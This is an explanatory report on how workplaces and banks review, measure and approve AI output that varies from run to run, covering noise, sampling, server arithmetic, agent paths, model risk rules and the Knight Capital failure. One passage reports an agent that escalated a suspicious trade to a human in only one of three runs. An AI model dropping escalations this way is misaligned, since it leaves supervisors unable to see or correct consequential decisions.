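# How workplaces review, approve and come to trust AI output that varies from run to run

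## Organizational routines and how workplaces check each other's work

An organizational routine is a repeated, recognizable pattern of interdependent actions carried out by several people or systems. Examples include hiring, closing the monthly accounts and handing over patients at the end of a shift. Michigan State University's *Organizational Routines*, a website for researchers in the field, describes routines as the main way organizations get work done. Many routines include a step where one person reviews another's work and decides whether it can go further.

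In the last few years, generative AI has taken over some steps in workplace routines. Generative AI systems, mostly large language models, produce text, code or images on request. They are nondeterministic, which means the same request can produce different outputs on different runs. In this report, an "automated colleague" is a system that does a step in a routine that a person would otherwise do. The term implies nothing about personhood.

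### A bank payment

Suppose a business emails its bank to request a €40,000 payment to a supplier it has never paid before. A clerk copies the supplier's name, the account number and the amount into a payment form. A second employee compares the form with the email and, because the supplier is new, calls the business on a number the bank already has on file. An officer with authority over payments of that size then releases the money.

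The second employee's work is review, which means examining an output for errors before anyone uses it. The officer's release is a sign-off, a named person's formal acceptance of an output, which makes that person answerable for it. One person sometimes does both, but they are different acts, because someone can sign without having reviewed.

In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter gave an influential account of what such patterns do for a firm. *What Is Routine Dynamics?* (Feldman, Pentland and colleagues, 2021) summarizes the account, part of which treats routines as memory. Organizations store knowledge in their routinized activities and "remember by doing". Perhaps nobody now at the bank recalls why the phone number must come from the file and never from the email, where a fraudster could supply a false one. The knowledge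 survives because people keep making the call, and it could be lost if they stopped for a few years.

Nelson and Winter also described routines as truces. The account managers at the bank want the customer's money to arrive today. The operations staff, who take the blame for wrong transfers, want time to check. Under the routine, requests that come in before three o'clock go out the same day, new suppliers get a phone call, and nobody reopens the argument over each payment. This suggests that the amount of checking in a routine may be as much a settlement between groups as a calculation of risk. Software that triples the number of payment forms upsets the settlement, because the operations staff must then find three times the hours or give each form a third of the attention, and the two groups have not agreed on which to do.

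### The routine as idea and as performance

Nelson and Winter thought of routines as regular and predictable. In *Reconceptualizing organizational routines as a source of flexibility and change*, Feldman and Pentland (2003) challenged the view that this regularity makes routines a source of inertia. They separated two aspects of any routine. The ostensive aspect is the general idea people have of the routine, such as "new suppliers get a phone call". The performative aspect is "specific actions, by specific people, in specific places and times", such as what the second employee did with this payment at 4:40 on a Friday afternoon.

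Routines differ from the documents that describe them, and Feldman and colleagues complain that the two are persistently confused. They cite a 1983 study by the anthropologist Lucy Suchman of filing in triplicate, which was officially a sequence of seven clearly defined steps. Real cases were messier, and the staff used their practical sense to make it look as if they had followed the sequence. A payment file with every box ticked is therefore good evidence that somebody completed the file, but weaker evidence that a phone call took place.

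Feldman and Pentland's larger claim is that performances can change the idea. Feldman, Pentland and colleagues (2016), in *Beyond Routines as Things*, spell out how. Each performance is an occasion for variation. People keep some variations because they are easier, more familiar or a better fit with other work, and they may not notice that they have varied anything. Say that on the Friday the customer's line is busy, the employee recognizes the supplier's name, and the payment goes through without a call. Nothing bad happens. After a dozen such Fridays the shared idea has become "call, unless you know the supplier", and that is what a new recruit learns, whatever the manual requires. (When the departures are from a safety rule, sociologists speak of the normalization of deviance.)

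Feldman and colleagues describe routines as at best "stable for now", and keeping one the same takes continual effort. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect review to drift, but it does not predict whether review will become looser or stricter. For example, an employee who catches a forged email may start calling to confirm every payment, and colleagues may copy the habit.

### Colleagues who vary

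People in the same job, looking at the same facts, disagree far more than their managers suppose. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman collected the evidence with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein in their 2021 book *Noise*. Econlib quotes their definition of system noise as "unwanted variability in judgments that should ideally be identical". An earlier article by Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, also titled *Noise*, describes a longtime customer of a financial services firm who accidentally sent the same application to two of its offices. The offices gave very different quotes, and the customer went to a competitor.

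The book's best-known evidence is a "noise audit" that two of its authors ran at an insurance company. Underwriters priced identical policies, and claims adjusters valued identical claims. *How noisy is your company?* (strategy+business, 2021), a review of the book, reports that the median difference was 55 percent between underwriters and 43 percent between adjusters. When the authors asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much variation they expected in expert judgments, the median answer was 10 percent. One executive at the insurer estimated that noise in underwriting cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars a year, counting both the business lost to high quotes and the losses on low ones.

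The 55 percent is the difference a customer might meet between two underwriters picked at random; the highest and lowest quotes lie further apart. Collins explains that the measure takes two people's judgments of one case, divides the gap between them by their average, and repeats this for every possible pair. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem With 'Noise'*, which reports that 48 underwriters took part, gives the example of one who sets a premium at $9,500 and another who sets it at $16,700. The gap of $7,200 is 55 percent of the $13,100 average. The calculation is easy to run because it doesn't need a correct premium, but for the same reason a firm whose underwriters all made the same mistake would score zero.

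Some of this variation is between people, as when one judge is harsher than another, but the same person's judgment also varies over time. Radiologists read the same mammogram differently on different days, and fingerprint examiners have changed their opinions when they saw the same prints again weeks later. Kahneman and his co-authors call this within-person variation "occasion noise", and it is the closest human counterpart to a machine that gives different answers to the same request.

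Institutions have long used checks to manage these problems. Many breast-screening programs have two readers examine each mammogram and use arbitration when they disagree. They do this because individual radiologists vary widely in how many cancers they miss, from none to more than half, according to strategy+business. The two-person rule, which governs access to nuclear weapons, requires two authorized people to act before something irreversible happens. Banks apply the same idea to payments and call it dual control or "four eyes". When a manager cannot judge a piece of work, such as a scientific manuscript or a change to a complicated program, peer review sends it to someone in the same specialty.

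If two readers each miss one flaw in five, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same flaw one time in twenty-five. If they share every blind spot, the second reader adds nothing and the figure stays at one in five. The benefit depends on independence, which is why *Noise* recommends combining judgments that people have made separately. The bank's check is weaker than it looks because the second employee starts from the clerk's completed form. If the form looks plausible, the employee is inclined to agree with it, whereas someone reading a mammogram that nobody has read yet has no earlier answer to agree with.

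### When the colleague is an AI system

When a language model reads the customer's email, fills in the payment form and adds a short note explaining what it did, several of the conditions that made the old checks work have changed, even though the routine looks the same on paper.

A rushed clerk leaves signs such as a half-empty field, a misspelled name or an unfinished note, and reviewers use these to decide where to look harder. A language model's note reads equally well whether the account number is right or wrong. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, describes outputs that are easy to reuse but whose correctness, fit and accountability often remain uncertain. A model can also complete more forms than a clerk, whose typing speed used to limit how many reached the reviewer in a day and so served as an unnoticed safeguard.

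Clerks may notice each other's mistakes because they have different bad habits, but copies of one model share the same ones. Running the model again therefore helps where chance caused the error and does little where the model has learned something wrong. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests of language models for the German public sector, gives some evidence of the relative size of these two effects. It used language models as judges to score other systems' answers, ran one judge ten times on the same answers, and also compared three different judges. The scores differed two to four times as much between judges as between repeated runs of one, and the differences were systematic.

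A reviewer learns over months that a certain clerk is careful with amounts and careless with dates. Similar knowledge about a model can become outdated overnight if the vendor replaces it. Successive versions of one product may well differ less than the unrelated judges in *MÖVE*, so how much an update changes the output is a guess. Repeated runs of the old version would give no warning of the change.

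A clerk who sends €40,000 to the wrong account will have to answer for it, which gives the clerk a reason to check the form before any reviewer sees it. An AI system has no career at risk, so the people around it bear all the accountability. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), an interview study, calls the result "accountability-authority asymmetry", in which workers stay accountable for outcomes after the authority to decide has moved to the AI system. Workers kept that authority when the system acted as an assistant, but when it acted as an arbiter, it made consequential decisions that they then had to explain.

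### "People are nondeterministic too"

The obvious objection is that none of this is new, and that an insurer that can cope with underwriters who differ by 55 percent can cope with a language model. On some tasks, models even vary less than people do. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) compared human and model ratings of unusual spellings and found less spread in the model's. As the study points out, this is perhaps unsurprising, because the human ratings came from people of different backgrounds, while the model ratings came from one model asked many times.

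In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 human experts barely agreed with one another. The average correlation between two experts' scores was 0.158, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. An AI judge's scores correlated at 0.715 with the experts' average. These two figures are not quite comparable, because an average of 16 people's scores is much less noisy than one person's. A fairer test would compare a single expert with the average of the other 15. The standard formula gives a correlation of roughly 0.34 for that comparison, still well below the AI judge's.

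Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, found the reverse. They gave ChatGPT Codex 5.2, which OpenAI has since superseded, the instructions from a 2016 statistics competition and collected 20 separate attempts at a script to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 datasets. Three scripts did not run. Eight did about as well as the middle of the original field of teams of PhD-level statisticians, and none matched the top entries. Two were wrong by more than 100 billion standard deviations, on a scale where 0.8 counts as a large effect. The human entries varied less and were better on average.

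The comparison is a little unfair to the model, since each human entry was presumably a team's best effort and the scripts were unselected output. But how the scripts failed matters more than how they did on average. An error of 100 billion standard deviations is harmless if anyone looks at the result. However, Perrett and colleagues traced the extreme errors to subtle mistakes in the code, such as weighting the sample incorrectly, which a reviewer who read only the script could easily have missed. Another script was off by about three standard deviations, a serious error that does not look absurd even in the result.

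Variation alone is no reason to keep AI systems out of a routine, since no underwriter is perfectly consistent either. But the safeguards that workplaces use for people don't carry over to AI. Second readers work because people's errors differ, and sign-off works partly because people have something to lose. In 2021, Insurance Thought Leadership listed algorithms among the book's remedies for human noise, on the ground that an algorithm given the same information will almost always make the same decision, but this is often untrue of generative AI.

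### What researchers have seen in workplaces

Ruissalo's *Transition to Human-AI Work* provides a useful baseline from before generative AI. It followed a Finnish accounting company through 66 interviews in 2020 and 2021 as the company introduced a machine-learning system that predicted the account and tax code for each invoice. The system was designed to list predictions below a set confidence threshold for an accountant to confirm or correct. Accountants could also switch it off for a particular client or supplier. Text from a language model does not come with a confidence score to show reviewers what to check.

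Chu, Baxter and Liu (2025), in *Exploring the Impacts of Generative AI on Artistic Innovation Routines*, studied a Chinese company that produces stage shows and employs over 300 professionals. In March 2023 its management decided to use generative AI throughout the firm. The researchers observed 14 management meetings that year, interviewed staff early and late in the study, and shadowed people at their desks. They found that the order of work had changed, with staff exploring problems and solutions at the same time and using generated material to communicate with each other. These changes were local and did not alter the overall form of the firm's routines.

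Chu and colleagues studied creativity, but their finding also matters for checking. Review usually happens when one person finishes a draft and another receives it. If drafting and judging run together, it becomes harder to say when the check took place. A show producer may be happy with that, since it wants variety from early drafts, but a bank would not be.

*Configuration Work* (Alcaras and Ricci, 2025) gives the most detailed account of individual workers. For seven months the researchers followed eight final-year master's students who were working in law firms, an embassy, international agencies and similar places, and they collected more than 600 of the students' conversations with language models. Prompting, evaluating and correcting the models added scattered effort that got in the way of existing routines, which the researchers call "cluttering". The students were thus doing a good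 deal of review privately, in a chat window, before any colleague saw a draft. Much workplace use is also unsanctioned, according to Alcaras and Ricci, and many workers hide it or play it down. A supervisor may therefore be reviewing a model's work while believing it is a junior's. Eight students at an elite Paris university are a narrow sample, though the researchers report similar observations from later groups, including one of mid-career artists and cultural producers.

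*Humans in the Loop* (2026), an MIT study of more than twenty companies in healthcare, retail, finance and manufacturing, found that workers with AI tools increasingly supervise a process they used to carry out by hand. Some of the new roles require skill in interpreting and troubleshooting, while others may be little more than tedious reading of generated content. Companies differed widely in how they deployed the tools, which suggests that the tedium depends at least partly on management decisions. Jha and Ansari (2025) interviewed engineers and managers for *Organizing Around AI* and found that how people use AI depends on how easily they can check the task. They use it to enhance their central work when they can verify the result; otherwise, they make the judgments themselves and give AI supporting chores such as summarizing and sorting.

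### Oversight and the question of erosion

Oversight covers everything an organization does to keep flawed outputs from causing harm: review and sign-off, the power to override a system, and the response after something goes wrong. The most direct measure of review is the catch rate, the share of flawed outputs that a reviewer stops. It differs from the approval rate, the share of all outputs that the reviewer lets through.

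Suppose the AI system at the bank prepares 1,000 payment forms, 50 of them flawed, and the second employee stops 40 of the 50 and approves everything else. The catch rate is 80 percent and the approval rate is 96 percent. Two years later, a better model produces only 10 flawed forms in 1,000, and the employee, who by now seldom sees one, stops 5. The approval rate has risen to 99.5 percent, and only 5 bad payments leave the bank instead of 10, but the catch rate has dropped to 50 percent. If the next version of the model goes back to 50 flawed forms and the catch rate stays the same, 25 of them will go out.

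Erosion of oversight is a decline in the catch rate over time that lower stakes do not justify and no other check makes up for. It is hard to tell from ordinary records whether this happens in real workplaces, or how fast. The bank, for example, knows how many forms the employee approved but not how many of those were wrong.

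## Why the same request gives different outputs, and how to measure it

To learn how many flawed forms its AI system produces, the bank could begin by sending the system one supplier's email ten times. It would probably get ten different replies, partly because language models are designed to use some randomness when they generate text. Less familiar causes are the vendor's servers, the documents the system looks up, the steps an agent happens to take first, and updates to the model. The bank can remove some of these causes but can't even observe others.

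### Sampling and temperature

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the note on a payment form so far reads "The supplier is", the next token might have a 70 percent chance of being "new" and a 20 percent chance of being "already". The model then calculates the next probabilities from the text including the chosen token, so a run that picked "already" may continue with "on file", and the rest of the note will follow from that.

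The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favors likely tokens. Raising it gives unlikely ones a better chance. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so in theory the same request always gives the same text.

Many current models no longer offer a temperature setting. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, from November 2026, tells developers to leave temperature out of their requests. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which gave language models a graduate economics exam, reports that OpenAI's reasoning models reject a temperature setting and that DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts one but ignores it. A company rule that says "run at temperature zero" may therefore be impossible to follow or have no effect.

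### Server load

Even where the setting works, it doesn't make output fully repeatable. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports a test of this and explains the cause. The lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to an open model with 235 billion parameters (the numbers a model acquires in training, and a rough measure of its size). It got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which came up 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, in a sentence about Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

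The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 1,000 + 4 + 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, adds the second 4, and rounds to 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, then rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

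A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch because this is faster than processing them one by one. The quickest way to divide up the additions depends on the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the service is. Dividing them differently changes the results slightly, usually by far too little to matter. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model chooses, and the text differs from that point on.

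The arithmetic is repeatable for a given batch of requests, although people often blame the variation on the chips, which do thousands of calculations at once and might finish them in any order. Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip and got exactly the same result every time. But customers can't control which other requests are in the batch. *Instability Floors* (2026), a study of fairness audits of clinical agents, notes that an auditor of a hosted model usually can't observe or control this either. In that study, three of the four models run locally stopped varying at temperature zero, while one hosted by an outside company did not.

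The lab fixed this by rewriting the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The fix slows processing, though. In a test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a 56 percent drop in a server's throughput when a single request needed the fix, because every other request in the batch had to take the slower route too. That may be why companies mostly use it for debugging and verification. Hosted services currently don't guarantee identical output, according to *GYROval* (2026).

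The effect of server load looks small on short questions. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) ran four models twice at temperature zero on 6,596 versions of school mathematics problems. Between 1.2 and 2.3 percent of the answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right. The changes went about equally in both directions, so average accuracy barely moved and would not have revealed them on its own.

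### Retrieved documents, agents and new versions

Many workplace systems search a store of documents and add what they find to the request before the model answers, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. If somebody has edited the supplier's file since Tuesday, or the search returns equally relevant passages in a different order, the model receives a different request even though the employee typed the same one. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) report in *LLM Output Drift* that setting the temperature to zero was not enough to make outputs consistent in their earlier tests at IBM, partly for this reason. They then used tie-breaking rules to fix the order of the passages.

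An agent is an AI system that can take actions with tools, such as editing files or running commands, as well as answering. Its early actions determine what information it has later. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) describes three runs in which Claude Sonnet 5 dealt with the same faulty record in a set of invented financial data. In each run, the model used the same four tools in the same order and decided to escalate. But in one run it searched for earlier fixes using a slightly different phrase and found nothing, so it had less evidence for its decision than in the other two, where it found an entry covering 50 earlier cases.

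The pattern held with GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. With these models, 94 to 95 percent of runs gave the most common decision for their case, but only 45 to 52 percent followed the most common path. A path here means the tools the agent used, what it entered into them and what they returned. With three runs per case, the score would be 33 percent even if every run took a different path, so the paths agreed less than 45 to 52 percent suggests.

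Some of these differences are harmless, such as two independent lookups happening in a different order. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026), which used older models, reports one that probably isn't. Claude Sonnet 4 received a trade record with a negative price and chose to quarantine it in all three runs. In the first run it also called the tool that escalates a case to a human, but the logs of the other two show no such call. A supervisor who saw only the word "quarantine" would not know that the escalation had varied.

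The model itself can also change. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that providers may put a new version behind an old name without announcing it. Some providers, including Cohere, let customers fix the random draws by supplying a number called a seed, but Cohere's documentation says that model updates may invalidate the seed. Customers can also miss the effects of an announced change. A firm that moves from Claude Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 without specifying how much effort the model should make will get "high" instead of "medium". Anthropic explains that the request still succeeds and only the cost, speed and results differ, and it advises customers to rerun their own tests.

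Ordinary variation can also hide real faults. In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's responses had become worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company at first had trouble telling these complaints apart from the usual ups and downs in what users report. The complaints kept coming and grew more frequent, so in late August it opened an investigation, which found three bugs in its infrastructure. A bank with only a few hundred forms a week would presumably have found it even harder to tell a fault from normal variation.

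### Variation in wording, facts and decisions

Both versions of Feynman's birthplace are correct, since Queens is part of New York City, so a count of 80 distinct answers may be less serious than it sounds. If the bank's system writes "the invoice matches the email" in one run and "the email matches the invoice" in the next, the difference doesn't matter to the reviewer. A different account number does matter because it changes a fact, as does "hold" in place of "pay" because it changes the decision. Most reviewers need to worry only about these two kinds of change, though exact wording sometimes matters too, as in a disclaimer that must follow a legal template word for word.

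The strictest measure is the identity rate, the share of runs that produce exactly the same text. Khatchadourian and Franco count two outputs as different if even one character changes. They also define factual drift, the share of runs in which the cited sources or the figures change, with a 5 percent tolerance for figures based on what accountants treat as material. Any tolerance has to suit the task. Five percent may be fine for a summary of annual results, but it would let through a payment of €41,500 in place of €40,000.

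The decision flip rate is the share of repeated runs that end in a different decision. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026), which tests systems that advise students, submits each case ten times and compares the later runs with the first. This can mislead for a single case. Suppose nine of the bank's ten runs propose paying and one proposes holding the payment. If the hold comes fifth, the flip rate is one in nine, or 11 percent. If it comes first, all nine later runs differ from it and the flip rate is 100 percent. Khatchadourian's score in *DFAH-Bench*, the share of runs that give the most common decision, would be 90 percent either way. The effect of run order averages out over many cases, but it is a good reason to check how two studies defined their percentages before comparing them.

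These measures show only whether runs agree. When the right answer is known, a firm can also measure the chance that all *k* runs succeed, which researchers write as pass^k. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes many papers for reporting only the success rate for one attempt, often estimated from one run.

### The IBM study and newer measurements

*LLM Output Drift* reports the most direct measurement for financial work, although its models date from 2025 or earlier. Khatchadourian and Franco gave five models three tasks: answering questions from large banks' annual reports, turning plain-language questions into database queries, and writing short client summaries in a fixed format. They ran each combination of model, task and temperature 16 times, for a total of 480 runs. The table shows identity rates in percent, at temperature zero unless noted.

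| Model | Document questions | Document questions at temperature 0.2 | Database queries | Client summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) | 100 | 56.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Granite-3 (8 billion) | 100 | 87.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.3 (70 billion) | 75 | 56.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral-Medium-2505 | 56.3 | 25 | 100 | 87.5 |
| GPT-OSS (120 billion) | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

How much the output varied depended heavily on the task. Four of the five models wrote the same database query every time, even at temperature 0.2, but answers to document questions varied for three models at temperature zero and for all five at 0.2. This is roughly what one would expect, since a prose answer has many more acceptable forms than a query.

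Khatchadourian and Franco also conclude that large models are unsuitable for regulated work, because inconsistency at that scale comes from the architecture. That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers from a model almost twice the size of GPT-OSS by changing only how the server did its arithmetic. The 12.5 percent, or 2 runs in 16, may have more to do with how one service ran one model than with the architecture. It also doesn't measure how often the facts changed. The perfect scores are uncertain too, since 16 identical runs are compatible with a true consistency rate as low as about 81 percent.

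Newer models still vary on open-ended work. In *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026) gave eight leading models 100 customer-support records and asked each model the same three questions ten times, including what the customers' main pain points were. Claude Fable 5 varied the least, but when the researchers compared two of its answers to the same question, on average 62 percent of the themes had no counterpart in the other answer. Some of this difference may be in wording, because the researchers matched themes by how similar their names were in meaning. In a second set of runs with Fable, the figure was 55 percent, but it fell to 36 percent with looser matching and rose to 81 percent with stricter matching.

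Results improved most when the model no longer chose the categories. With Claude Opus 4.8 and 1,000 records, the share of unmatched themes dropped from 77 to 10 percent when the system used a fixed list of categories and records already labeled with them. Bagal and colleagues point out that rebuilding the list could bring the instability back. Splitting the job among ten parallel calls to the model, with an eleventh to combine the results, did not help.

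*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) has the most useful figures for agents that change records. The study ran each model 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunds, insurance claims and requests for access to software. Software checked whether each run had changed the right records and no others. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5 percent of attempts and completed 47.5 percent of the tasks correctly all 20 times. Kimi-K3, an open model, succeeded in 57.4 percent of attempts, about 9 points lower, but completed only 17.6 percent of the tasks correctly all 20 times, about 30 points lower. A buyer who compared only the single-attempt scores would have missed most of the difference. Many failed runs also ended cleanly after making valid changes to records, so someone skimming the results would not have noticed them.

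If Opus 5 had had the same 66.5 percent chance of success on every task, it would have passed all 20 runs on about 0.03 percent of tasks. It actually did so on nearly half, and succeeded about 36 percent of the time on the rest, so its failures were concentrated in particular tasks. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) suggests sorting tasks into those an agent always, sometimes and never completes. That would be more useful than an average to a firm deciding where to put its reviewers.

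An agent can look perfectly consistent on tasks it never completes, and Khatchadourian and Franco say they measured repeatability, not correctness. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on multi-stage analysis, 11 of 13 agents never got all three attempts right on one class of tasks, and the failures recurred from one attempt to the next. If the bank's system misreads a certain supplier's invoice layout, it may produce the same wrong account number ten times out of ten.

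### How many runs are enough

Suppose the bank's system gets 5 percent of forms wrong, or 50 in every 1,000. It will pass a one-form trial 95 percent of the time, so a successful demonstration is almost no evidence that the system is reliable. Even a 20-form test will finish without a mistake 36 percent of the time (0.95^20).

To be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 percent, the bank needs about 300 runs with no errors. A system with a 1 percent error rate would have less than a 5 percent chance of producing that many clean runs, since 0.99 to the power of 299 is just under 0.05. As a rule of thumb, after *n* runs without an error, the highest plausible error rate is about 3 divided by *n*.

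However, a zero-error requirement will often reject good systems. A system with a true error rate of 0.5 percent, half the permitted level, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 300 runs without an error. If the bank allows one error, it needs about 475 runs to support the same conclusion. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting the minimum acceptable results before the runs begin. Otherwise, a team that sees one failure in 300 runs will be tempted to decide afterwards that one failure is acceptable.

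Agreement figures also depend on how many times the tester repeats each case. A system that is right 90 percent of the time is right in all three of three runs 73 percent of the time, and in all eight of eight runs 43 percent of the time. As Khatchadourian notes, only the number of chances to see a difference has changed. Khatchadourian's study ran each case eight times on local models and three times on hosted models, so the hosted models had the easier test.

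A few runs are also a poor guide to any single case. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) looked for applications on which a DeepSeek model's decisions varied, and selected 65 that the model had approved in one, two or three of four runs. Over 34 further runs, only 24 of the 65 had approval rates between 25 and 75 percent. This is expected by chance, because an application that a model approves nine times in ten will still get a split result in about a third of four-run tests.

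Sending one email 300 times shows only how the system handles that email. To estimate the system's error rate on its actual work, the bank needs 300 different requests, drawn from the mix it receives, and someone who knows the right answer to each. The result applies only to the model version the bank tested, so the bank must start the count again when the vendor replaces that version.

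## How banks approve models, control changes and limit overrides

Banks retested their models after every change long before they had language models. They use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, price securities and estimate how much they could lose in a bad week. An error in one of these models can affect thousands of decisions before anyone notices. Bankers call the work of preventing and containing such errors model risk management.

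*Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually known as SR 11-7, was the main US text on the subject for fifteen years. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it in 2011 and replaced it in April 2026. SR 11-7 describes the approval routine more fully than its successor does.

### From inventory to revalidation

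Suppose a bank has built a model that estimates how likely a small business is to default on a loan. The lending department becomes the model's owner and is accountable for how people use it and how well it performs. The bank adds the model to its inventory, a bank-wide list that records each model's purpose, inputs, restrictions and last update, who is responsible for it, and how long the bank expects it to remain valid. The developers write documentation that should let someone new to the model understand how it works and where it is weak.

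Validators then test it. They should generally be people who did not build the model, will not use it and have no stake in the result. They examine the reasoning and data behind it and change the inputs to see how the estimates respond. They also compare the estimates with another model's (benchmarking) and with what borrowers actually did (back-testing). The agencies called the underlying principle "effective challenge" and thought it depended on incentives, competence and influence. A validator who finds a serious flaw has not provided effective challenge if nobody senior will act on it.

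The bank approves a model for a stated use, so one tested on loans to shops needs more work before the bank uses it for loans to farms. If validators find significant deficiencies, the bank should keep the model out of use or allow it only under tight constraints. After launch, staff monitor the model's results, review it at least once a year and validate any material change. Internal auditors check that these steps happen but don't repeat them.

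People examine the model closely a few times and then let it produce thousands of estimates that nobody reads one by one, whereas with payments an employee looks at every form. Relying on a few close examinations is reasonable as long as each new estimate comes from the same formula that the validators tested.

### Tests that assume a fixed model

Validators often rebuild a model from its documentation and check that their copy gives the same numbers. SR 11-7 did not explicitly require this, but its documentation standard makes it possible. If the copy of a loan-scoring formula gives different numbers, either the documentation or the code is wrong. A bank can't rebuild a language model that runs on a vendor's server because it doesn't have the parameters, and the IBM study of output drift found that even the original may give different outputs from one run to the next.

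Tests that change the inputs also become harder to interpret. Under SR 11-7, a large change in output after a small change in input could indicate an unstable model. A language model's output can change even when the input doesn't, so validators first have to measure that variation. Suppose the bank's payment system proposes paying in nine runs out of ten, but in only seven out of ten when the customer's email includes a greeting. That difference could be chance. If the system proposes paying 80 percent of the time with or without the greeting, two sets of ten runs will differ by at least two about 40 percent of the time. With 100 runs of each version, a result of 90 against 70 would be convincing evidence that the greeting matters.

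The agencies expected banks that benchmarked one model against another to investigate discrepancies between the two. When the output varies, a discrepancy may disappear on a second run, and a busy validator will be tempted to rerun the case until the models agree. It would be better to decide beforehand how many times to run each case and to keep all the results.

Change control poses the biggest problem. SR 11-7 called for banks to let only approved people alter a model's code and to log every change. A bank can do this for its own prompts, settings and documents, but a vendor can alter a hosted model without the bank's approval. The model inventory also becomes harder to keep, because the guidance called for a separate entry for any variation of a model that warrants its own validation. By that logic, one language model that fills in payment forms and answers complaints needs two entries,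 and a substantial rewrite of either prompt may need a third.

Some tests carry over better. Back-testing can cope with some randomness because it judges the model on many forecasts, not on any single one. The agencies also recommended running an old and a revised model side by side and comparing both with actual outcomes. If the revised model did no better, it probably needed more work before it replaced the original. The bank could compare two versions of its payment system in the same way, but it would need a lot of cases. If the old version gets 12 forms in 300 wrong and the new one gets 9 wrong, the difference could easily be luck. If the vendor is about to withdraw the old version, the bank may have to switch whatever the comparison shows. SR 11-7 called for banks to have contingency plans for losing a vendor's model.

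### Knight Capital's missing server

Change control can fail even when software's output doesn't vary from run to run. On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading volume in listed US shares, lost over $460 million because of a mistake in installing a software update. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what happened.

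Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Its servers still held the code for a feature called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. A counter was meant to stop Power Peg once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. In 2012 engineers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched it on, a yes-or-no marker on an order.

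A technician then forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work, and nobody checked it. The flag now started the new code on seven servers, but on the eighth it started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter.

From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. After the market opened at 9:30, the faulty code turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Senior staff could see a large position building, but their monitoring screen didn't display the limits and had no link to the router that could stop the orders. While trying to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from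 the seven servers where it worked, and Power Peg started running on those too.

The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented this. It also criticized Knight's response to an incident in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate real quotes, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added a checklist item, but did not check more broadly whether its other systems could send bad orders. In March 2012 its chief executive signed an annual certification that was supposed to state that the firm's controls complied with the SEC's market access rule. Because of a drafting error, it stated only that Knight had "processes" for complying, and the chief executive did not notice. Knight settled with the SEC (2013) for $12 million, in the first case the agency brought under that rule.

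The faulty code behaved the same way every time. Any order with the flag would start Power Peg on the eighth server, so one test order per server would have exposed the mistake, as would comparing the files on the eight machines. A fault in a hosted language model is harder to find before launch, because the output varies enough that one test can pass by luck, and the bank can't inspect the vendor's files.

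Whether output varies from run to run makes much less difference to limiting the damage afterwards. The SEC noted that Knight had no control to compare the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it, and no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned. Such a control would work just as well on an agent that takes a different path on every run, because the control depends only on what comes out. The failed repair is also a warning for firms that plan to handle a bad model update by restoring the previous version, which is safe only if they know what that version will do with today's requests.

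### What replaced SR 11-7

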